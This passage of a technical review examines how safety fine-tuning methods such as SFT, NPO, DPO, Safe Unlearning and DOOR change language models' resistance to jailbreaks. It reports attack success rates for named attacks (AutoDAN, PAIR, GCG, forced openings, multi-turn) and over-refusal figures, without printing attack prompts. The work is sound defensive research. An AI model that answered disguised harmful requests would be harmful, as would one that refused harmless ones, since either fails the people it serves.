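A model turns its logits $z$ into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the earlier example, a model has three possible answers to a harmful request. Training can raise the probability of the refusal, as SFT does, or lower the probability of the harmful answer. Lowering an answer's probability changes the logits in the opposite direction from raising it. The table shows one step of each kind, with a step size of 1.

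| | Refusal | Harmful | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Logit change from raising the refusal | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Probability after that step | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Logit change from lowering the harmful answer | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Probability after that step | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

While the refusal is still unlikely and the harmful answer likely, raising the probability of the refusal reduces the harmful answer more than pushing down the harmful answer directly. This is because a training step is larger when its target is less probable.

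Later in training the order reverses. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.98 and gives each of the other two answers with probability 0.01. Raising the refusal changes the logits by only (0.02, −0.01, −0.01), while lowering the harmful answer changes them by (0.98, −0.99, 0.01). SFT now barely changes the logits, but the negative gradient pushes the harmful logit down about a hundred times as hard.

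This could matter a lot for jailbreaks. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time looks safe in an ordinary test, but if a jailbreak disguises the request and raises the harmful answer's logit by 5, the probability rises to 60%. If training had first lowered that logit by 10, the same jailbreak would leave the probability below 0.01%. This calculation assumes that the logit stays lowered when the request is disguised, which only experiments can establish.

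When training lowers the probability of one answer, the logits of the others rise in proportion to their probabilities. Most of the freed probability therefore goes to answers that were already likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

### Why gradient ascent runs away and NPO doesn't

The simplest way to push down harmful answers is to reverse SFT, a method called gradient ascent. It minimises

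$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_h}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_h$ is a set of harmful answers. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce this loss further. The push also gets stronger as the answer disappears, from 0.3 to 0.99 in the example. Long after the model has stopped giving harmful answers, training keeps changing the weights at full strength, including weights that the model needs for everything else.

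Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They used a benchmark for "unlearning", which means making a model forget part of its training data. The benchmark consists of biographies of 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

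Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

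$W$ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The researchers proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The constant $\beta$ determines how soon the push fades. When a harmful answer has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability, $W$ is 0.002 with $\beta=1$, 0.06 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.67 with $\beta=0.1$. A thousandfold drop is small for a long text, since halving the probability of each of 40 tokens makes the whole answer about a trillion times less likely. With a small $\beta$, NPO can lower an answer's probability very far before the push weakens, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

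NPO slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO preserved the model's general ability only when combined with SFT on the other authors. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) tested models on the same benchmark with a jailbreak prompt and found that those trained with NPO gave incoherent answers about the forgotten authors, while those trained with DPO gave more coherent ones.

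### One hundred harmful requests

The main evidence on jailbreaks comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024, revised 2025). They reasoned that jailbreaks take endless forms but lead to similar answers. Someone might ask for a bomb recipe through a role-play or in a made-up format, but the recipe is the same. A model that can hardly write the recipe should resist both requests, even if it recognises neither as a jailbreak.

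The researchers split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, evenly between training and testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons, and an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked all of these answers by hand. They put no jailbreak prompts in the training data, so every jailbreak in the tests was new to the models. They also mixed in 1,000 harmless conversations to preserve general ability.

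They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in several ways:

- SFT used the refusals and the harmless conversations.
- DPO used pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, with an SFT term for the harmless conversations. Its results depended heavily on $\beta$, so the researchers reported one run with a large value and one with a small value.
- Safe Unlearning added an NPO term on the harmful answers to the two SFT terms.

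The table gives the results for Llama-3.1. The first five columns show ASR on the 100 unseen requests, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests that sound alarming. AutoDAN is an automated search for readable jailbreak prompts.

| Training | Plain request | Human-written templates | AutoDAN | PAIR | Forced opening | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
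| Harmless data only | 25.0% | 67.8% | 91.0% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| SFT | 17.0% | 54.3% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 24.1% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 14.0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 15.0% | 0% | 29.6% |

SFT on refusals barely helped against jailbreaks. Also training the model against harmful answers reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 78% to 42% or less, and almost to zero in two versions. But with those two versions, Llama also refused about a third of the harmless requests, so part of the resistance may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

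The Mistral results are more persuasive on this point. AutoDAN's success rate was 77% after SFT but 4% after Safe Unlearning, while over-refusal rose only from 5.6% to 7.2%. DPO did worse on this trade-off, with over-refusal rates of 17.6% and 24.4%. A model can evidently become much more resistant to jailbreaks without refusing many more harmless requests, although the researchers didn't explain why this worked on Mistral and not on Llama.

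Every training answer came from another model, yet the gains over SFT were larger than in any direct comparison of SFT with RL on the same prompts. A model can therefore become much more resistant to jailbreaks without training on its own answers. Stored wrong answers made little difference in the chemistry experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues, but it measured forgetting, not jailbreak resistance.

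### Why it carries over to new requests

Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of harmful answers to the unseen requests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so higher perplexity means less likely text. On Llama, it was 1.71 after training on harmless data, 1.74 after SFT and about 590,000 after Safe Unlearning. SFT had taught the model some refusals but had barely made the harmful answers less likely.

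They conclude that a model has to lose most of its ability to write harmful answers before it can resist jailbreaks well. Most of their results fit this, but one, from DPO with a large $\beta$, doesn't fit easily. It left Llama's perplexity on harmful answers at 2.2, yet the ASR for forced openings was 12%, compared with 88% after SFT. Perplexity is an average over the whole answer, so DPO may have made a few decisive tokens much less likely and left the rest unchanged.

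The effect carried over to new topics partly because harmful answers have a lot in common. For example, "Use a fake ID" can appear in a plan for smuggling and in instructions for buying a gun. On an unseen request about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" in "a criminal organization" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004 after Safe Unlearning. General phrases also became much less likely, but only in harmful contexts. The probability of "Here" as the first word fell from 0.23 to almost nothing in a harmful answer, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 in an answer about Japanese business etiquette.

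The models also kept most related harmless knowledge. Llama gave useful answers to 97 of 100 benign questions on neighbouring topics, such as the legal uses of a VPN, and Mistral to 99. The questions in the over-refusal test sounded more alarming, which probably explains why Llama refused 29.6% of them.

PAIR still succeeded 15% of the time on Llama and 26% on Mistral after Safe Unlearning. Many of the successful attacks involved open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article denying the scale of the Armenian genocide. Instructions for a pipe bomb share a fairly fixed set of steps, but such an article can be written in many ways, so pushing down a few examples covers few of the possible versions. The researchers found similar weaknesses with implicit bias and with requests that are harmful only under a particular policy.

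Safe Unlearning also needed its positive terms. Without the SFT term on refusals, the models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition, such as "useruseruser". The softmax example would suggest this, since nothing trained the models on what to write in place of the harmful answer. Without the harmless conversations, Llama's score on a chat benchmark fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

Model size made little difference to the gap. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, GCG succeeded 62% to 64% of the time after SFT and 1% to 5% after Safe Unlearning. The researchers didn't report over-refusal for these models.

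### Why the gap may overstate the negative gradient

The SFT baseline was weak. After SFT, Llama still answered 16% of the harmful requests from the training set when asked plainly, and Mistral answered 25%. DPO and Safe Unlearning brought both figures to zero. Each method made four passes over 100 examples, which was apparently too little for SFT to teach the models even the refusals in the training data. As Ren and colleagues found with reasoning, stopping SFT early can make the method look poor. More SFT would probably have helped on plain requests and might have helped on disguised ones.

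The SFT training data also contained no harmful answers, so moving from SFT to DPO or Safe Unlearning adds both a negative gradient and 100 examples of harmful answers. A fairer SFT baseline would include harmful text in its training examples without training the model against it.

The two DPO runs use identical data, but lowering $\beta$ both pushes harmful answers much further down and loosens the anchor to the reference model. DPO multiplies each update by $\sigma(-\beta\,g)$, where $g$ is how much the refusal's log-probability has risen relative to the harmful answer's since training began. This factor falls below 5% once $\beta g$ exceeds 3. With $\beta=1$, the push has nearly stopped when $g$ reaches 3, but with $\beta=0.1$ it continues until $g$ reaches 30. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 42% to 0% with the lower $\beta$, which could come from either effect, and no choice of $\beta$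 can separate them. The drop does show that staying close to the reference model wasn't what made these models resistant.

### Splitting DPO into two parts

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, supply something close to the missing SFT baseline. They began with a criticism of DPO. Let $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the change in an answer's probability since the start, and let $y_s$ and $y_h$ be the safe and harmful answers. If the model chooses whole answers from a single softmax, the DPO update is

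$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\rho(y_h)^\beta}{\rho(y_s)^\beta+\rho(y_h)^\beta}\,\big(\nabla_\theta z_{y_s}-\nabla_\theta z_{y_h}\big)$$

The bracket raises the refusal's logit and lowers the harmful answer's by the same amount. In the three-answer example, adding the two logit changes gives (0.8, −0.7, −0.1) + (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) = (1, −1, 0), so the logit for "other" stays the same.

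The fraction in front starts at one half and scales both pushes. Suppose the harmful answer has fallen to a thousandth of its starting probability and the refusal is no more likely than before. With $\beta=0.5$, the value that Zhao and colleagues used, the fraction is now 0.03. DPO has almost stopped raising the refusal's probability, even though the model may still rarely refuse. This happens because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which DPO can widen just by making the harmful one less likely.

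With only three possible answers, this would do little damage, because most of the probability taken from the harmful answer would go to the refusal. A real model has far more possible answers. It also writes token by token, so the two pushes cancel neatly only at the point where the refusal and the harmful answer diverge. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the updates for each token and finds the same factor in front of both.

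In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), adding DPO after SFT made a model better at deciding when to refuse requests in Hausa but worse at writing the refusals. After DPO, the model refused every harmful request and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, an improvement on SFT alone. But 94% to 95% of its refusals were poorly written. With SFT alone, 32% to 45% of answers to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality.

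Zhao and colleagues replaced DPO with two separate terms, in a method called DOOR:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,\,y_{h,<k})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_h)$$

The refusal term now weakens only as the refusal itself approaches certainty, as in ordinary SFT, and no longer when the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The symbol $y_{h,<k}$ stands for the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point. The model sees the request followed by this opening and learns to continue with a refusal. After "Step 1: Gather", for example, the training text continues with something like "Sorry, I can't provide that information".

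Without the NPO term, this is SFT on partly harmful openings. That is nearly the test the on-policy studies lacked, but the openings don't come from the model being trained.

### What each part adds

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless instructions. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples wrote the harmful answers. The table shows ASR under four attacks and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. Each cell gives the Llama result first, then the Gemma result.

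| Training | Forced opening | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 19.8 / 9.8 | 52.1 / 55.4 | 40.9 / 42.2 |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 13.6 / 2.0 | 51.1 / 50.5 | 39.6 / 40.0 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 13.8 / 4.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 | 45.6 / 43.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 48.9 / 52.5 | 40.7 / 40.7 |
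| DOOR with token weights | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 8.8 / 2.0 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 44.0 / 44.0 |

*Harmful openings* made by far the largest difference when the attacker forced the start of the answer. SFT with harmful openings reduced the ASR from 54.7% to 7.1% on Llama and from 34.6% to 1.0% on Gemma. In a separate ablation, each method did much better with the openings than without. Models trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the forced opening got longer. DPO benefited less from the openings than SFT did, as expected from the gradient analysis if DPO is poor at teaching the refusal.

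NPO alone, which lowers the probability of harmful answers without raising that of refusals, gave results close to DPO's under forced openings and worse than those of SFT with harmful openings. So DPO behaved here more like a way to suppress harmful text than a way to teach refusals. After a harmful opening, the DPO model was less likely than the original model to produce the refusals from the training data.

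Comparing the SFT row with the row for DOOR, which combines SFT with NPO, isolates the effect of the negative gradient better than anything in the work of Zhang and colleagues, because the SFT and DOOR models had both seen harmful text. Adding NPO reduced GCG's success rate by another 5 points on both Llama and Gemma and AutoDAN's by 4 points on Llama, while XSTest refusals rose by about 1 point. It improved results by less than 2 points under forced openings, where SFT had left little room for improvement. Under multi-turn attacks, which lead up to the harmful request over several messages, it helped slightly on Llama and hurt slightly on Gemma, but each difference amounts to only two conversations out of about 100 per model.

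For the last row, the researchers gave more weight to the refusal tokens that a DPO-trained model favoured more than the reference model did, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. This helped most against multi-turn attacks on Gemma but raised XSTest refusals by more than 3 points. In a smaller experiment, they tried plain gradient ascent, which badly damaged general ability.

SFT did better than DPO under forced openings here, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. In their experiment, SFT failed against 88% of forced openings and DPO against 12% or fewer. The studies differ in several ways, but the obvious explanation is that the SFT data now included examples of how to recover. Much of DPO's advantage in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from training on harmful text at all, rather than from the negative gradient.

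The researchers optimised the GCG and AutoDAN attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones. An attacker who optimised against the trained model would probably do better, and it isn't clear that the NPO term would still add 5 points. The XSTest rates are useful only for comparing rows, because the baseline of 40.9% is implausibly high. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, measured 3.2% for the same Llama model, so the two groups probably counted different prompts or different kinds of refusal.

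### Mixed results from newer tests

The 2026 experiments support the claim that negative gradients help in some settings, but not that they help in general. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT with ORPO, a relative of DPO, by training three base models and testing the trained models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model | ASR, SFT | ASR, ORPO | Harmless requests refused, SFT | Harmless requests refused, ORPO |
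|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% | 3.4% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 18.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

ORPO was better on both measures with every model, so over-refusal can't explain its lower ASR. A reference model can't explain it either, because ORPO doesn't use one. But some of the gap could come from ORPO's larger amount of safety training. Although the researchers describe the data as matched, the SFT set had 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO set had 11,179 prompts built from safety data.

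In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) found much weaker generalization from pushing down harmful answers alone. They ran gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples, 400 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used, together with SFT on medical questions. The four resulting models never gave a harmful answer to a plain harmful request, but when the researchers put similar requests into 20 unseen jailbreak templates, the attack success rate was between 21% and 42%.

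These models had not learned to refuse. Instead, the researchers' software replaced near-random output with a fixed refusal, so jailbreaks that restored fluent text got past both the training and the software. DPO on 40,000 pairs did far better with two Llama models, letting through 2.5% to 6.7%, but it still let through 20% to 29% with two OLMo models. More negative examples evidently don't guarantee protection against new ways of disguising harmful requests, and the starting model matters a good deal.

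Wang and colleagues retested Safe Unlearning on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared it with RSFT, which fine-tunes a model to refuse over several rounds. On Llama 3, the two methods were almost equal. AutoDAN attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time with Safe Unlearning and 6.5% with RSFT on one set of requests, and 10.8% and 13.9% on another. On a large mix of jailbreaks, the success rate was 15.7% with Safe Unlearning and 15.1% with RSFT, hardly better than the original model's 16.4%. Safe Unlearning's clearest advantage was on Llama 2, where its over-refusal rate was 27.8%, compared with 36.4% for RSFT.

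The original models in this retest were already hard to jailbreak, which left less room for a gap than in the first study, but a stronger fine-tuning baseline still removed most of Safe Unlearning's lead. The researchers' method, JPU, had the lowest ASR in nearly every test without training directly against harmful answers. It repeatedly searched for jailbreaks that worked on the current model, trained the model to refuse them, and moved the model's internal representations towards those of safe answers. On the mixed jailbreaks, its ASR was 4.4% with Llama 2 and 12.2% with Llama 3. However, JPU had the advantage of training on some of the same harmful questions as the test, disguised differently.

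## Whose answers are raised and whose are pushed down

Most of the experiments on negative gradients trained models against harmful answers that other models had written, while on-policy distillation corrected the model's own answers. This difference matters because the effect of pushing down an answer depends on whether the model would ever have given it, and on whether the preferred answer comes from the same source as the rejected one.

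### One algorithm, seven sources of pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, changed only where DPO's preference pairs came from. They first gave the same SFT, on general and safety examples, to six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They then ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

In three of the seven sets of pairs, the preferred answer always came from outside and the rejected answer was always the model's own. The outside answers came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or SafeRLHF's human-preferred answers. In three other sets, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool of the model's own answers, answers from six small models, or answers from eleven models including GPT-4o. The last set was SafeRLHF's original pairs, in which both answers came from outside and people labeled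 them. The table shows the ASR after training.

| Preferred over rejected | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Larger model over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 54.8% |
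| Best over worst, six small models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28.3% |
| Best over worst, eleven models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best over worst, own answers | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14.3% |

Pairs written entirely by the model itself gave the lowest ASR on all six models, and the three mixed sets gave the highest. The test used only 100 requests, so a rate of 16% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. The gap between the mixed pairs and the model's own is far larger than that, but the gap between 27% and 30% on Qwen2 could easily be noise.

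The researchers call their test a jailbreaking test, but the example they print is a plain request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The results are therefore better evidence about openly harmful requests than about disguised ones. The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal.

The choice of judge matters here too. The table uses GPT-4o's ratings and counts an attack as successful only if the response gets the most harmful rating. When the researchers looked for stock refusal phrases instead, pairs from the pool of eleven models gave the lowest ASR, or tied for it, on every model. On Llama 2, the model's own pairs gave an ASR of 66% by this test, slightly worse than the 64% for pairs with GPT-4o. Models trained on the large pool probably picked up the usual "Sorry, but I can't", while those trained on their own answers refused in different words.

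### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues think the mixed pairs let the model take a shortcut. GPT-4o writes differently from a small model, so the small model can lower the loss by sounding more like GPT-4o, without learning which requests are harmful.

The training curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were preferred, but fell slowly when both answers in each pair came from the model itself. A linear classifier could also tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's almost perfectly, whereas its scores for the model's own preferred and rejected answers overlapped.

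A small change in style can satisfy DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, the push on a pair nearly stops once the preferred answer has gained 30 in log-probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers have 100 tokens, making each preferred token about 16% more likely and each rejected token about 14% less likely is enough, and a change of tone could plausibly do that.

Pairs can also be too hard to tell apart. Across all the models and sources, the attack success rate was lowest when the classifier was moderately successful at telling the two answers apart. The researchers suggest that very similar answers may hardly differ in safety either.

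The shortcut remains an inference, because the researchers couldn't find the cue. In an experiment that trained the model to favor human-preferred answers over its own, matching the average length of the two sides changed the ASR only from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. Either the cue is subtler than these, or the mixed pairs have another problem.

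### Matched pairs and correct labels

One possible problem is how the answers were labelled. In the three mixed sets, the model's own answer was always the rejected one, whatever it contained. These models had already had safety SFT, so DPO presumably pushed down some refusals. In the other four sets, a person or a reward model had judged which of the two answers was better. The three mixed sets all had an average ASR above 50%, while none of the other four exceeded 29%.

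Two rows of the table have the same preferred answers and differ only in the rejected ones. The model wrote neither answer in the original SafeRLHF pairs. Replacing only the rejected answers with the model's own made it less safe, raising the average ASR from 25.7% to 56.5%. This supports using matched pairs, with both answers from similar sources, as much as it supports sampling from the model.

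The best evidence for training on a model's own answers comes from the three sets that the same reward model labelled. Among these sets, the average ASR was 14.3% with the model's own answers, compared with 22.2% and 28.3% with the two pools. ASR was lower with own answers on every individual model, though some of the gaps are small.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, varied the preferred answer instead, while training a small model for the Chinese video company Bilibili. The rejected answer was always the model's own. When the preferred answers were refusals written by people, to which the model assigned very low probability, it refused too often and forgot other things it had learned. It had neither problem when the preferred answers were refusals it had written itself under an instruction to refuse. They published no figures for this comparison.

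Their mismatched pairs made the model refuse too much, while those in *More is Less* left models answering too many harmful requests. A style shortcut could cause either problem, depending on what the outside answers have in common. If they are all refusals, for example, a model that imitates them will refuse more.

But mismatched pairs sometimes work. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models on pairs of answers, with the safe one from Mistral 7B or Phi-3 and the harmful one from the model being trained. The attack success rate fell by 10% to 30% on topics and kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. For most of the models, about 2,000 pairs gave most of the gain.

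This success suggests that differences in style aren't enough to ruin DPO. It probably worked partly because the researchers used only prompts that the model had answered unsafely, so the rejected answers really were harmful. They also started from chat models with extensive safety training and included jailbreaks in the training prompts. However, Llama 3.1 70B came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable in the main experiments.

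### Where the probability goes

Even a correctly labelled pair pushes down only one harmful answer, and a model can usually give others. Suppose it refuses a request with probability 0.05, gives one set of harmful instructions with probability 0.5, gives a second set with probability 0.4, and says something else with probability 0.05. If training pushes down only the first set, that set's logit falls by $1-0.5=0.5$, and the logit of each other answer rises by that answer's probability.

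| | Refusal | First harmful answer | Second harmful answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Logit change, first step | +0.05 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.05 |
| Probability after one step | 5.2% | 30.2% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Probability after three steps | 2.2% | 2.4% | 93.2% | 2.2% |

The second harmful answer's logit rises eight times as much as the refusal's. After three steps, the model almost never gives the first harmful answer, but the total chance of a harmful answer has risen from 90% to about 96%.

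DPO helps by raising the refusal at the same time. Together, the two pushes change the logits by (+1, −1, 0, 0), which raises the refusal's probability from 5% to 18% in one step. The step also raises the second harmful answer from 40% to 52%, even though that answer wasn't in the preference pair.

Fresh sampling avoids this, because a model that starts giving the second answer more often will soon produce it in training. If only refusals earn a reward, the average RL update from the starting probabilities is (+0.0475, −0.025, −0.02, −0.0025), which lowers both harmful answers. But this update is about twenty times smaller than the DPO step, because the model rarely refuses.

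Pushing down a rejected answer from another model can make refusals less likely. Suppose the model would give that answer only once in a thousand tries, and the other probabilities are nearly the same as before. Pushing it down raises the logits of the two harmful answers the model does give by 0.5 and 0.4. One step cuts the chance of a refusal from 5% to 3.4%.

### When both answers are refusals

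In these examples each answer has its own logit, so a DPO pair always makes the refusal more likely. In a real model, answers share internal features, and DPO can make refusals less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this when they tried to make two chat models safer. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

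For each prompt in this experiment, the model itself wrote two answers, and a judge labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal was always ranked above a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. But both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In those pairs, DPO pushed down one refusal in favour of the other.

The researchers use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the preferred answer loses probability during DPO. To see how this can happen, consider answers of a single token. The logit of token $v$ is the dot product of a vector for that token, $W_v$, with a vector that the model computes from the text so far. If training changes only the second vector, a DPO step changes the logits by

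$$\Delta z_v \;\propto\; \langle W_v,\; W_{y_c}-W_{y_r}\rangle$$

Suppose the token vectors have two coordinates, one for how firmly the answer refuses and one for politeness. A polite refusal is (1, 1), a blunt one is (2, 0), and complying is (−2, 0). Training the model to prefer the polite refusal to the blunt one moves it in the direction (−1, 1). That leaves the polite refusal's logit unchanged, lowers the blunt one's by 2 and raises the logit for complying by 2. If the three probabilities started at 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance of complying rises from 10% to 57%. Training has widened the gap between the two refusals, as intended, but partly by making the model less firm.

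Razin and colleagues saw the same thing with real words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

For longer answers, they predict displacement from the similarity of the two answers inside the model. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Their score is

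$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts that the preferred answer will lose more probability. Using a version that corrects for length, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less. DPO on pairs written by a range of other models, with labels from people, caused no displacement.

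This seems to contradict *More is Less*, where the model's own pairs worked best. Those pairs probably worked better because more of them contrasted a safe answer with a harmful one. A reward model chose the best and worst of several answers, and the models that wrote them may have refused less consistently. Pairs of two refusals may also have weakened the DPO baseline of Kim and colleagues. GRPO with a simple pass-or-fail reward avoids this problem because it learns nothing from a group made up entirely of refusals.

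### Near-perfect training scores and no refusals

A model that almost never refuses has the opposite problem. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with nearly every harmful request. In one attempt with the first version, they ran DPO on pairs the model had written itself, preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. Training accuracy reached nearly 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

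The training accuracy is misleading because it counts the pairs in which the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer since training began, even if the harmful answer is still far more likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the reported rewards show that the refusals became about 5,000 times as likely and the harmful answers about a sixth as likely. If a refusal started at one in ten million, it would now appear about once in 2,000 answers.

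Menezes and colleagues blame the failure on the model's strong tendency to comply and the small dataset. The run also lasted only 153 steps. Two other attempts, which used pairs that didn't come from the model, failed too, so the result doesn't count against using the model's own answers in particular. SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, did work. It raised the second version's refusal rate on 218 harmful requests from 1–3% to 97.2%, though the model also wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests.

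Pairs of a model's own answers are probably most useful when the model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies. SFT on written refusals can get a model to start doing both.

### Why stored negatives become unstable

Stored answers also become outdated as the model learns. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this is worse for bad answers than for good ones. Let $\mu$ be the fixed source of the answers, with a reward of 1 for good ones and −1 for bad ones. Plain REINFORCE on these answers then maximises

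$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\;-\;\sum_{y\ \text{bad}}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The first sum reaches its maximum when the model matches the good answers, so training on them converges. The second amounts to gradient ascent on the loss for the bad answers, which has no upper limit. This does little harm with fresh samples, because a model rarely trains on answers it rarely gives. But a stored answer is used as often as it appears in the file, even if the model has almost stopped giving it.

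Their remedy multiplies the weight of each bad answer by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right)$$

and leaves good answers at full weight. If a harmful answer had a probability of 0.4 when the model wrote it and now has 0.004, its weight falls to 0.01. This imitates fresh sampling for the bad answers, while rare good answers still get a strong push.

The researchers tested the method on school maths problems with Llama 3 8B, using stored solutions and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions didn't state an answer in the required form. PPO stopped improving early. DPO did better than both but much worse than the new method. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but much less accurate, so the wrong solutions were useful once their weights could shrink. Accuracy was highest when wrong solutions had 80%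 to 90% of the total weight.

How much DPO's push fades depends on the gap between the two answers, not on how unlikely the rejected one already is. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push on rejected answers that have become extremely unlikely, because pushing them down further does little good and can take probability from the preferred answer and unrelated ones. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* similarly reports that running DPO for too long on outside answers makes even the preferred answers less likely, which it attributes to the squeezing effect.

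### What the negative half does over a whole run

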